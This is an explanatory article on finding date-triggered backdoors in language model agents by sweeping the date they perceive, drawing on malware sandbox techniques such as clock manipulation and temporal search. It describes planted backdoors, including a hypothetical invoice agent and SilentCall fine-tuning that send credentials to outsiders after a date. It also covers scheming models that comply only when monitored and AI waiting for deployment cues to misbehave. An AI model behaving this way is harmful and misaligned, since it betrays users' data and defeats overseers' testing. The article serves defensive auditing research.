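# Changing the date a language model agent perceives to find date-triggered behavior

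## What date-conditioned behavior is and why ordinary tests miss it

Date-conditioned behavior is any change in what a language model does that depends on the date it perceives. Much of it is harmless or even necessary. For example, a payroll assistant should apply a new tax rate when the new tax year begins. The worrying case is a model that behaves well until a certain date and then does something harmful. Developers test models before release, which is usually before that date, so their tests can miss the harmful behavior. Malware analysts deal with programs like this by changing the computer's clock and watching what happens. An auditor could do the same to a language model with a date sweep, which means running the same tasks many times, changing only the date the model perceives, and comparing the results.

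The concern is greatest for agents, language models that take actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. At each step the model makes a plan, retrieves material from a memory store and calls a tool, and the results of all three go back into the text it reads at the next step. The software that runs the loop is the harness. It builds the model's prompt, executes the tool calls and returns their results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes the harness as also supplying credentials and applying approval rules. The harness places a system prompt before the user's request, a block of standing instructions and facts that often includes today's date.

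### A model has no clock

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, which contain no clock. Any information the model has about the date comes from one of two places.

First, the weights themselves give a model a rough impression of the present date, because its training data contains little or nothing from after a certain point, the training cutoff. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) lists the vendor-stated cutoffs for several current models: June 2026 for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and the end of April 2026 or earlier for GPT-6.1 Sol. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, when asked for the year, gave answers within a year of the point where the data from the later stages of training ended.

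The other place a model can get the date is its context, meaning everything it reads during a run. Usually no one deliberately puts the date there. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that the chat templates of many open models, the code that formats requests, insert the current date from the computer's clock. None of the eleven evaluation packages they audited fixes that date by default, so the same test sends a different prompt each day. Commercial services can also add the date without showing the user. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, left GPT-5.1's system prompt empty, and the model still had the right date because the server had added it.

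Without such help, agents are poor at accounting for elapsed time. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents conversations with gaps of varying length before the last question. The agents had to either look the information up again or rely on the earlier answer, and their choices were compared with those of human annotators. Without timestamps on the messages, the agents matched the annotators about as often as random guessing would. With timestamps, the best model still scored under 65% on a scale where chance is 50%.

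An agent with a clock tool can look up the date when it isn't given one. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), agents called the clock in 158 of 210 responses when the user's message gave no date, but in only 30 of 210 when it did. The second figure is encouraging for an auditor, because an agent given a date usually doesn't look up another, so a tester can change the date like any other input.

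### The trigger as a condition

A backdoor is a hidden behavior (the payload) that someone has deliberately trained into a model, together with the condition that brings it out (the trigger). Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example. A model is trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" at the front and changes the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion. After training, the model agrees with the wrong suggestion on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase, so its firing rate is close to 1. Its accuracy on prompts without the phrase stays at about 0.88, so a tester who does not guess the phrase sees nothing unusual.

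A trigger need not be a phrase. Matsuoka describes the general case as a policy with two branches, which in simplified notation looks like this:

$$a \sim \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{harmful}} & \text{if } T(x, e, m, h) = 1 \\ \pi_{\text{normal}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the agent's output or action, and each $\pi$ is a branch of the policy, which gives every possible action a probability. The user's input is $x$, the environment (retrieved documents, tool descriptions) is $e$, persistent memory is $m$, and the harness state is $h$. $T$ is a predicate, or yes-or-no test, on those four things. The system follows the harmful policy if $T$ is true and the normal one otherwise. A date can enter through any of the four. The user may mention a deadline, a file may carry a timestamp, a memory entry may record when a project began, and the harness may print the date in the system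 prompt.

The rule can also be stored outside the weights. As Matsuoka points out, an instruction planted in an agent's memory or in the harness configuration can produce the same two branches even when the model itself is clean. The two cases may look identical from outside, but replacing the model removes only a backdoor in the weights.

Suppose a company deploys an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent carries a backdoor whose predicate is true whenever the perceived date is 1 January 2028 or later, and whose payload is an unrequested command that copies the suppliers' bank details to an outside address. In October and November 2027, the company tests the agent on a thousand invoices in several languages, including some forged ones, and has a person read every command. The harness writes the current date into each system prompt, so every run has a date before 2028, $T$ is 0,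 and the agent takes the normal branch. On 1 January 2028, the agent starts copying the bank details, although only the date in the prompt has changed.

A bit of probability shows how little those thousand passes were worth. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, work through a similar case, an AI coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant misbehaves on a fixed 1% of tasks, it passes any one test with probability 0.99. A clean record on $n$ tests then changes the odds like this:

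$$\text{odds after testing} = \text{odds before} \times q^{\,n}$$

with $q = 0.99$. After 1,000 clean tests the odds that the assistant is misaligned have gone from even to less than 1 in 20,000. For the invoice agent $q$ is exactly 1, because a bad agent passes every test held before the date. The odds stay where they started, and a million more tests would leave them there. Harder tests would not help either, as long as they all share the one input that matters.

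Companies have already exploited this gap in their products. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other manufacturers' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a firmware update. HP had programmed the change to begin several months after the update, which made it harder to detect. Matsuoka recounts that researchers in 2024 trained language models to change their behavior according to a stated year, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations.

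If the company had told the invoice agent in October that it was 2 January 2028, $T$ would have been true and a single run might have exposed the payload. Changing the date can trigger the behavior because $T$ depends on the date the agent perceives, so the method works only to the extent that the agent accepts the false date.

### Where the condition comes from

A model can develop a harmful dependence on the date without a backdoor. Training can create this dependence by accident, or the model may conclude that its circumstances have changed and act on that conclusion.

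The most direct way for a model to acquire date-conditioned behavior is for someone to plant it. The developer can do this, and so can anyone who fine-tunes a released model or shares a poisoned adapter, a small set of added weights that changes how a base model behaves. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) cites earlier work that put a time condition into tool-using models. Since the attacker picks the condition and wants it to work, the planted behavior would probably start abruptly when the condition is met and appear in a high share of runs where it holds.

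Accidental conditions are likely to be less sharply defined. The best evidence for them comes from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026). In *Conditional misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were harmless and 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the same complaint about a road trip. The training data contained no bad advice to bored travelers, so the model had generalized from the poisoned recipes to broader misbehavior linked to the sea.

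*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reviews a related phenomenon called natural backdoors, which are weaknesses that act like triggers even though the training data was benign. Neither work concerns dates. If the bad examples in a training set happened to cluster under a particular year, the same mechanism could presumably tie misbehavior to that year, but this is an inference from the fish example.

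There is less direct evidence that models learn date associations by accident. In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some wondered whether it had learned from its training data that people work less in that month. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that one developer got answers 5% shorter when the prompt gave the month as December instead of May, but called this explanation unproven.

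The best-measured effect of changing the date is a diffuse sensitivity. Zahran and colleagues changed only the date, across six models and four benchmarks whose answers do not depend on it. Moving between two plausible dates switched a median of 6.6% of test items between right and wrong, and moving by a single day switched 4.3%. Most of these flips cancelled out, so overall accuracy shifted by a median of only 2.3 percentage points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models on multiple-choice questions under dates from the whole of 2024 and found no days that were consistently good or bad across models. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would give. This looks like noise specific to each model rather than a learned rule about, say, December. An auditor who changes the date and sees some change in behavior has therefore not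 yet found a trigger.

The remaining possibility requires no stored date. A scheming AI behaves as its developers intend when it believes they are training or evaluating it, and pursues its own goals when it believes they are not. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition from earlier work and build a model that came to follow company policy far more often when a file in its environment showed that someone was monitoring the session. All the training that produced this behavior took place under monitoring, where a model that always complies earns the same reward as one that complies only when monitored.

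The cue in that experiment was the monitoring file, so extending the result to dates is an argument by analogy. If every training episode carries a date before 2028, a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only until 2028 also earn the same reward. A model might also treat a date long after its own release as a sign that testing is over. Kovařík and colleagues analyze what a strategic AI would do if it sometimes met evidence that could appear only in deployment. If such evidence is likely enough to appear, the AI's best policy can be to comply in every test and wait for it, in which case adding tests doesn't help. A date after the end of testing is this kind of evidence unless testers change the date the model sees.

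Their model also suggests that testers would benefit from making tests and deployment indistinguishable. In the simplest version, a misaligned AI that cannot tell the two apart does best to misbehave on about one task in a thousand, and it then passes all 1,000 tests only about 37% of the time. Convincing false dates would remove one of the many cues that separate the two settings.

Testers need to distinguish this behavior from legitimate date dependence. For example, who holds an office and whether a flight booking needs rechecking both depend on the date. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) grades answers by what someone could reasonably have known on a given day. An answer may say that an event is scheduled, but it fails if it describes an event that had not yet happened as finished. On 1 January 2028, the invoice agent might start applying a new sales tax rate and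 also start copying out bank details. A date sweep would show both changes at the same point, but only the new tax rate follows from the task. The easiest way to avoid this confusion is to use tasks where the correct behavior doesn't depend on the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this by checking that none of their multiple-choice questions depended on time.

### Kinds of time condition

"After 1 January 2028" is one form a time condition can take. Writing $d$ for the perceived date, the invoice agent's trigger could have had any of these:

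| Condition | When the predicate is true | Version for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single day | $d = d_0$ | Only on 1 January 2028 |
| Window | $d_0 \le d \le d_1$ | Throughout January 2028 |
| Threshold | $d \ge d_0$ | From 1 January 2028 onwards |
| Elapsed time | $d - s \ge k$ | 90 days after the first invoice |
| Event | The context reports event $E$ | Once the company has announced a merger |

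The first three depend on absolute time, meaning a calendar date. Real computer worms have used date triggers too. The three differ in how much of the calendar they cover. Any date far enough in the future meets a threshold, but a tester can skip a single day without noticing. Windows can also recur, as the supposed December laziness would have.

Elapsed time is measured from a starting point. The model's weights contain no record of when anything began, so the agent must be able to read the start time somewhere, such as in a memory entry or the timestamp on an old file. Changing today's date in the system prompt helps only if that record exists and stays unchanged. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a prototype backdoor that stays dormant after its trigger appears, for a period the attacker controls, and then succeeds about 99% of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs stays above 94%.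 *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* reviews other designs that wait for a particular sequence of interactions, which is closer to counting interactions than to measuring time.

Events are the type of trigger least directly tied to a calendar date. *ContextBench* (2025) uses a version of Llama 2 trained to respond normally to news headlines from 2017 to 2019 and to print a hostile phrase in response to headlines from July 2023. The headlines stand in for the date, so a tester who changed only the date line in the system prompt and left old news in the context would have no reason to expect the phrase.

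## How malware analysts manipulate time

Malware analysts have seen most of these time conditions in ordinary programs. They usually study a suspicious program by running it in a sandbox, an isolated and often simulated computer that records what the program does to files, the network and other programs. The sandbox supplies everything the program can read, including the time, so the analyst can set a false one. Analysts can rarely wait for the real date, because a large security company may have hundreds of thousands of files to examine each day.

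For *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues measured how long malware sandboxes run a program. They wrote a harmless program that contacted their server every ten seconds, and submitted it to VirusTotal, which passes files on to many antivirus companies, and to other online sandboxes. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it. Of these, 23 ran it once, for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and five ran it several times, for two or three minutes each time. The remaining four shortened the program's pauses, so all its messages arrived in a burst. A program that did nothing for its first five minutes would have shown no activity in 28 of the 32 sandboxes.

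### Moving the clock and skipping the wait

If a program waits for a calendar date, the simplest test is to set the sandbox's clock past that date and then start the program. This suits malware like GoldMax, which stores its trigger date and time as a single number, according to *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (MITRE ATT&CK, 2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages that were available on NuGet, a public code library for Microsoft's .NET platform, and the same test suits most of them. The database packages check the clock on every query. After a fixed date, 8 August 2027 in one case and 29 November 2028 in others, each query has a 20% chance of shutting down the application.

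The analyst still has to choose the date and the number of runs. With the clock at 2029, each query has a one-in-five chance of causing a shutdown, so it takes 14 queries to push the chance of seeing one above 95%. Another of the packages, Sharp7Extend, shuts down industrial control software from the day of installation until 6 June 2028, so moving the clock to 2029 would hide the shutdowns.

If a program waits before acting, the analyst can skip the wait. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) calls a delay "explicit" when the program tells the operating system to pause it. A sandbox can intercept that request and return immediately, which analysts call sleep patching. Interception doesn't help when the program keeps itself busy instead, because there is no pause to intercept. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018) describes malware that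 runs irrelevant, harmless instructions until the sandbox's time is up.

Skipping a pause also creates a mismatch between the length of the pause and the time that passes on the clock. MITRE ATT&CK lists the program ThiefQuest, which reads the clock, sleeps, reads the clock again and compares the difference with the length of the sleep. If the sandbox skips a ten-minute pause, the clock shows that no time has passed. Küchler and colleagues avoided this in their own sandbox by adding the length of every skipped pause to the system time. FireEye's patent *Detecting delayed activation malware using a run-time monitoring agent and time-dilation logic* describes a more elaborate version, in which the sandbox answers each request for the time with a false, later time and includes the added delay in all its later answers.

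But a computer has several clocks, and an analyst has to fake the time on all of them. The malware EvilBunny checked the time with three system functions before and after sleeping, and aborted if the results suggested it was in a sandbox. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* notes that malware can also read the processor's high-resolution counter to see whether a piece of code takes abnormally long to run.

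When the analyst moves the clock also matters. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the XCSSET malware waits twelve hours from the creation time of a certain file before it runs further modules. Setting the clock forward before starting XCSSET doesn't shorten the wait, because the file gets the new date too. The analyst has to let the program create the file first and then move the clock.

Skipping time can even suppress the behavior the analyst wants to see. Some malware stays inactive unless a person clicks or types within a set period. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* reports that such samples stayed inactive when time was accelerated, presumably because the period ended before any input could occur.

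These difficulties are a fairly minor problem for analysts of everyday malware. In Küchler and colleagues' collection, 14% of the malicious samples called a sleep function, but only 3.1% slept for more than three minutes. Some malware waits much longer: SUNBURST stayed dormant for up to two weeks after it got into a network, and Crimson can wait 15 days after infecting a machine before it downloads its final payload.

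### Why running the clock fast can fail

An analyst who doesn't know the trigger date might start the program today and speed up the clock so that a year passes in an hour. *Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) shows why this can fail, using the example of Kama Sutra, or Nyxem, a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine). *The Nyxem Email Virus* (Moore and Shannon) reports that the worm overwrote documents on the 3rd of every month from February 2006. But according to *Temporal Search*, it checks the day of the month only once, 30 minutes after the infection or a restart of the computer.

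Suppose the analyst infects a machine on 1 January and speeds up the clock. After 30 simulated minutes, the worm checks the date, finds that it isn't the 3rd, and never checks again, so it deletes no files for the rest of the year. The condition combines relative time (the 30 minutes) with absolute time (the day of the month), and one continuous run covers only one combination of the two. Kaspersky Lab's *Nyxem.e scheduled to strike on February 3rd* also gives the 30-minute delay after startup but describes the worm as checking the time regularly, so the claim of a single check rests on Crandall and colleagues' analysis.

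An analyst who knew the rule could set the clock to the 3rd, infect the machine and wait half an hour, but would hardly need the test. Without knowing the rule, an analyst would do better to set the clock to each day of the month in turn, infect a clean machine each time and run it for more than 30 minutes. This date sweep would catch Kama Sutra whether the worm checks the date once or repeatedly.

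Crandall and colleagues raised further objections to fast-forwarding. Malware can easily notice such an extreme distortion of time. A worm that starts hundreds of threads also slows the virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), so the worm may get no processor time during the simulated hour that matters. If something does happen, the analyst still doesn't know which condition caused it.

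### Temporal search

Their alternative, temporal search, looks inside the running machine for the code that compares the current time with the trigger date, so the machine never has to reach that date. It starts from how a computer keeps time. In the PCs they studied, a timer chip interrupted the processor at a fixed rate, 100 times a second under Windows XP and Linux 2.4. At each interrupt, the operating system added a constant to a counter in memory. Windows, for example, counts units of 100 nanoseconds from 1 January 1601, and its library functions calculate the date from that counter.

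The analysts searched all of memory for each system's counter instead of looking up its location, because a worm may have tampered with the operating system. They ran the virtual machine in four stages of about eight seconds, each at a slightly different rate of perceived time (time as measured inside the virtual machine). In the Linux example, the rates ranged from about 0.72 to 1.37 times real time. During each stage, they counted how often software updated each memory location. Software updated one Linux timer 677 times in the slowest stage and 937 times in the fastest.

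Changing the speed of perceived time distinguishes timers from counters that only track how much work the machine is doing. When the analysts ran Kama Sutra and ranked memory locations against real time, 202 others ranked above the group containing the Windows clock. Ranking the same data against perceived time put that group first. The experiments changed the speed by 10 to 35%, but Crandall and colleagues estimate that a change slightly larger than the timers' own error, which is typically no more than 2%, would be enough.

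The analysts then filtered the 100 best candidates by how their values changed. A timer changes by the same amount at every update, whereas a lock that programs take and release goes down by one and then up by one. Ten updates were enough to tell them apart. Some timers depend on faster ones. Linux, for example, advances its seconds counter only when a microseconds counter reaches a million. The analysts made the simulated processor reverse the result of that comparison, so the seconds counter advanced 100 times a second and the original search could find it.

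After locating the timers, the analysts used symbolic execution, which follows a value through a program as an expression instead of a plain number. Their tool, DACODA, attached a label to whatever the worm read from the timer and updated the expression at each step. If a program reads a labeled byte, adds 4 and jumps elsewhere when the result exceeds 55, the tool records the condition "label + 4 > 55", or its opposite if the program doesn't jump. The analyst learns what the program compares the time with even on a day when the condition is false. The analyst can then reverse the outcome of the comparison to trigger the next behavior without waiting for it.

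### From a comparison to a date: Code Red

In Code Red, a 2001 worm, the tool found code that compares the day of the month with 20 and 28. This fits the worm's known behavior. According to CAIDA, an internet measurement center, the worm stopped spreading on the 20th of each month and then flooded the White House website with traffic until the 28th.

A comparison with "20" is still not a date, because the worm made it only after a long calculation had turned the timer's value into a day, a month and a year. That calculation starts from a count of days, subtracts the length of each complete year, then the length of each complete month, and finally adds one. Crandall and colleagues worked through it backwards with a standard tool of program analysis, the weakest precondition. This is the least demanding condition that must hold before a command so that a given condition holds after it. For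 a command that assigns the expression $e$ to the variable $v$, the rule is:

$$wp(v := e,\; B) = B \text{ with every } v \text{ replaced by } e$$

In the worked example the machine's date lies in late February 2006. Let $m$ be the number of days left once the calculation has removed all complete months, and $y$ the number left once it has removed all complete years but no months. The day of the month is $m + 1$, and the worm's comparison requires it to be at least 20. The calendar code adds a limit of its own. It stopped subtracting months at February, which had 28 days, so $m$ must be below 28. Together:

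$$m + 1 \ge 20 \ \text{ and } \ m < 28 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 19 \le m \le 27$$

One step earlier, the calculation subtracted the 31 days of January, so $y = m + 31$ and:

$$50 \le y \le 58$$

Undoing the subtraction of each year in the same way leads back to the timer. The machine will take this path through the code from the start of 20 February 2006 until 11:59 pm on 28 February. The analyst then sets the timer to the moment after this range, resumes the program and repeats the process to find what comes next. Code Red tests neither the month nor the year, so its attack recurs every month.

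At first, the virtual network sent no reply when Code Red tried to connect to other machines. The worm's threads were left waiting, so the analysts wrongly concluded that the worm checks the date only once. When they made the network refuse the connections, as real machines would, each thread checked the date again after every connection attempt.

### Sober.X and the limits of the local clock

Changing a machine's clock does not affect a program that gets the date elsewhere. The Sober.X worm got the date from public time servers on the internet, using a list of 40. F-Secure, an antivirus company, pointed out that the worm would not activate before 6 January 2006 even on a computer whose clock was wrong. In *The Exact Activation Time for Sober*, a post on the company's blog, Mikko (2006) explained that the worm's download phase would begin everywhere at midnight UTC.

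Crandall and colleagues therefore had to imitate the time servers. They answered the worm's address lookups with the address of their own machine, which ran substitute time services, so the worm took its date from them. The tracing still found nothing useful. Sober.X calculates the number of days since 29 October 2005 and acts when the result is 23, 68 or 69. It does this calculation in Visual Basic, which represents dates as text, and the tool could not follow the conversions.

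Across the six worms, the automatic tracing recovered conditions on the day of the month for four and nothing useful for the other two:

| Worm | When it acts | What the tracing found |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | Attacks from the 20th to the 28th of each month | Both limits |
| Blaster.E | Attacks from September to December, and from the 16th in other months | The day only |
| Klez.A | Destroys files on the 13th of every other month, from January | The day only |
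| MyParty.A | Spreads from 25 to 29 January 2002 | The day, but not the month or a usable year |
| Kama Sutra | Deletes files on the 3rd, if its check falls on that day | Nothing useful |
| Sober.X | Acts 23, 68 and 69 days after 29 October 2005 | Nothing useful |

The tool missed months and years because programs calculate them in loops. The month number depends on how many times a loop has run, and no direct formula links it to the timer. Crandall and colleagues concluded from manual analysis that a tool able to track loops would find all the conditions.

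Much of the method was also manual. The software found the basic timers and recorded the comparisons, but people had to separate the worm's comparisons from those of Windows, find the slower counters and work out the timetable. Human experts had already done the whole analysis for Sober.X months ahead by taking the worm's code apart. They worked out which web addresses it would contact, and the hosting companies blocked those addresses.

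An attacker who knew about the method could make it less effective by passing the time through a channel that the tool doesn't follow, or by using arithmetic that makes the backward reasoning much harder. Crandall and colleagues leave open whether malware could hide a countdown cryptographically.

### Comparing two runs

Analysts can also compare a program's behavior on two machines instead of examining its instructions. In *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware*, Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues used this method to catch malware that behaves harmlessly when it detects a sandbox. They ran each sample on a reference machine without the analysis software and recorded its system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) and the answers. Then they ran it in the sandbox and played back the recorded answers, including file contents, network data and the time. Since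 the program got the same inputs in both runs, a lasting difference in its system calls suggested that it had detected the sandbox in some other way, such as from the behavior of the simulated processor.

The playback was essential. Of ten malicious samples known to contain no sandbox checks, five behaved differently in the two runs without playback, but all ten matched with it. The system flagged all ten samples packed with tools that detect the sandbox or fail in it, as well as six versions of a known malicious program to which the analysts had added sandbox checks. The system tolerated small differences in the order and number of requests, because timing alone can produce them.

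As built, the system cannot find a date trigger because it replays the same recorded time in the sandbox. A program set to misbehave in 2028 would behave well in both runs and pass. To look for date triggers with the same design, an analyst would change the time but keep the machine and all other inputs the same. The five mismatches show how much harmless variation could be mistaken for an effect of the date without these controls.

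Comparisons like this still leave open how long each run should last. Küchler and colleagues ran 100,000 programs, 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. Most finished within two minutes or kept going for more than ten. Of the code that ran at all, 98% ran within the first two minutes, and a classifier trained to recognize malware did no better with longer recordings. They recommend two minutes for most purposes. The 98% is easy to misread, because it excludes code that never ran during the test.

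That 98% is a share of the code that ran within 15 minutes. A typical run executed only 10 to 40% of all the code in the program. Code that waits for next year is left out of the first figure and counts as unexecuted in the second. The results are good evidence that two minutes are enough to classify ordinary malware, but they provide no evidence about behavior tied to a date. How long to run a program also depends on what the analyst is looking for. Küchler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which five minutes revealed only 23.6% of the network addresses that malware contacted within an hour.

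### What carries over to language models

The methods that treat the program as a closed box transfer to agents fairly directly, though only by analogy, since nobody in this literature tested them on language models. An auditor who changes the date has to change it everywhere the agent can read it, just as a sandbox has to keep its clocks consistent. The silent network in the Code Red example suggests that the rest of the test environment should respond as a real one would. Repeated runs of the same malware didn't always match, which suggests first measuring how much an agent's behavior varies while the date stays the same. This matters more for language models because they usually pick their words partly at random.

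Auditing an agent is easier than analyzing malware in one respect. The agent reads the date as text, so the auditor can start a new run under any date without simulating the months in between.

The tracing does not carry over to language models, because they can acquire a date condition without any instruction that compares dates. In the NuGet packages, the comparison with 8 August 2027 is a line of code that anyone can read, within a malicious part of about 20 lines. A compiled worm contains the same kind of comparison as a processor instruction, which DACODA could catch. *SilentCall* (2026) instead describes an agent that acquired its date condition through fine-tuning on pairs of conversations. Each pair is identical, except that the poisoned conversation has a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sends credentials to an outsider. The trained agent makes that call only when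 the system date is in 2026.

Neither the harness nor the code that runs the model compares the date with 2026. Training has spread that condition over the weights. In a standard language model, the processor carries out essentially the same multiplications and additions whatever year the prompt contains, and the year changes only the numbers involved. A tracing tool would therefore find no jump that depends on the date, so there would be no comparison to reverse and no starting point for the backward reasoning. The whole network could in principle be written as a single formula, but it would have billions of terms. Many of them would multiply date-dependent numbers by each other, and Crandall and colleagues list multiplication among the operations that can defeat their analysis. Researchers who look inside backdoored models instead compare activations, the intermediate numbers a network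 computes, as in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*.

The auditor therefore loses the most useful property of temporal search, which is that a run under one date can reveal a trigger set for another. An analyst who ran Code Red on the 10th of the month would have seen it compare the day with 20, ten days before the 20th. But an auditor who runs the *SilentCall* agent under a date in 2025 sees it doing its job, with no sign that 2026 is special. There is also no written rule that defines exactly when the agent makes the call. It might also do so if the prompt gave the year in words, or only mentioned an event from 2026. That depends on how the agent generalized from its training examples, and an outside observer can find out only through further runs.

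## How a language model infers the current date

An auditor can check whether a model has accepted a new date by looking at the year it states when asked and the year its verb tenses imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University measured both and found that they agree to within about a year once a model is fully trained. But a new date in the prompt usually changes the stated year and leaves the year implied by the tenses mostly unchanged.

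### The year implied by verb tense

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "In 1960 there", most of the probability goes to "was" and "were". After "In 2040 there", most of it goes to "is", "are" and "will". The associative year is the first year at which the balance tips:

$$\text{associative year} = \min\{\, y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{future}) \,\}$$

Here $p_y(\text{past})$ is the total probability of "was" and "were" after "In $y$ there", and $p_y(\text{future})$ is the total for "is", "are" and "will". $p_y(\text{future})$ includes present-tense verbs because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

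Suppose that after "In 2022 there", a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to past verbs and 0.22 to the others. The probabilities are 0.52 and 0.41 for 2023, and 0.38 and 0.55 for 2024. The associative year is then 2024, the first year for which the other verbs are more probable than past verbs. These probabilities are invented, but 2024 is the measured associative year of OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with training data up to December 2023.

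These prompts don't give the current date. The model learns which tense to use during pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict ordinary text. People writing in 2023 mostly put 2019 in the past tense, and the model does the same. Researchers can check this with OLMo2 because its training data is public. OLMo2 was pre-trained in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, curated set. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted the verbs that follow "In [year] there" in samples of each. The counts implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The year implied by the models' own tenses also rose between stages, from 2021 to 2023 for the version with one billion parameters (OLMo2-1B) and from 2022 to 2024 for the seven-billion version. Later training barely changed the models' implied years.

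The models were much worse at inferring the year from events. The group tried prompts that name an event instead of a year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games were in 2026, well after OLMo2's data ends, yet the models still preferred past verbs. The group also asked for the latest instance of recurring things, such as the most recent host city of the Summer Olympics. Models that had only been pre-trained gave an up-to-date answer for 4% of prompts and a real but older one for 81%. These models are small, and larger ones may do better, but an auditor can't assume that mentioning a recent event will make a model infer that the current date is after that event.

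### Estimating where the training data ends

Because the associative year follows the training data, it can also be used to estimate the training cutoff. The group tested this on 13 base models, which have only been through pre-training, and compared it with an earlier method based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The earlier method takes versions of the same texts from different months and picks the month whose versions the model predicts best.

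| Base model | Training data ends | Associative year | Perplexity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, Pythia-1.4B, GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | 2019 | March 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | February or March 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | January 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
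| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | December 2023 | 2022 | November 2020 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Llama 3.1-8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

The associative year missed the cutoff by 0.85 years on average, and the perplexity method missed it by 2.71 years. Nearly all of this difference comes from the eight newer models, for which perplexity was off by between three and just over five years. For the five models whose data ends in 2020, it was off by only six months. The associative year fell before the cutoff year in eight models and after it in one. Adding a month to the prompt cut the average error to 0.75 years, although the estimate for OLMo2-7B was January 2029, five years too late.

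Both methods need the model's probabilities, which an outside auditor may not have. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses only the model's answers. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked them by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers would have been hard to guess before the news broke. They then sorted each model's scores by date and ran an algorithm that finds sudden drops.

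Asking a model for its cutoff worked badly. Grok-4 answered November 2023, but its scores held up until late 2024, which matches the November 2024 cutoff that its developer, xAI, had declared. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, but its scores didn't drop until September 2023, and OpenAI had declared a July 2024 cutoff. An auditor who relied on these answers could choose a test date believing that the model knows nothing about it, when the model knows a good deal.

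Some models have no single cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped for events from February 2023 onward and again for events from December 2024 onward. It declined 29% of questions about events before the first drop, 47% between the two and 95% after the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the middle period reflects a later, less extensive round of training. Refusals make such results harder to interpret, because developers can train a model to decline questions about events covered in its training data.

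### The year a model states

The declarative year is the year a model gives when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, including "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year." They took the model's most probable answer to each prompt, averaged the ten answers and rounded the result to a whole year. If nine answers were 2023 and one was 2021, the average would be 2022.8 and the declarative year would be 2023.

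Unlike the associative year, this one appears only after pre-training. At the end of pre-training, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model gave its chosen year a probability of about 6%. The model then went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned from example requests paired with good answers. Afterward, it answered all ten prompts with 2023, with an average probability of 60%.

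To find out what in the fine-tuning caused this, the group retrained OLMo2-1B on altered copies of the data. In one copy, they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. The retrained model still gave one year consistently, but that year changed to 2021. In other copies, they added a constant to all the years, and the stated year moved by almost exactly that amount. With 200 years added, the model gave the year as 2223. Fine-tuning on any examples seems to teach a model to answer consistently, and the years in those examples largely determine the answer. Anyone who fine-tunes a released model can therefore change the year it states without editing the prompt.

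### What happens inside the model

The two years also seem to depend on different internal processes. As a model reads, each layer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a fixed way of combining those numbers into one value. The group looked for a direction in OLMo2-7B that controls which tense the model uses.

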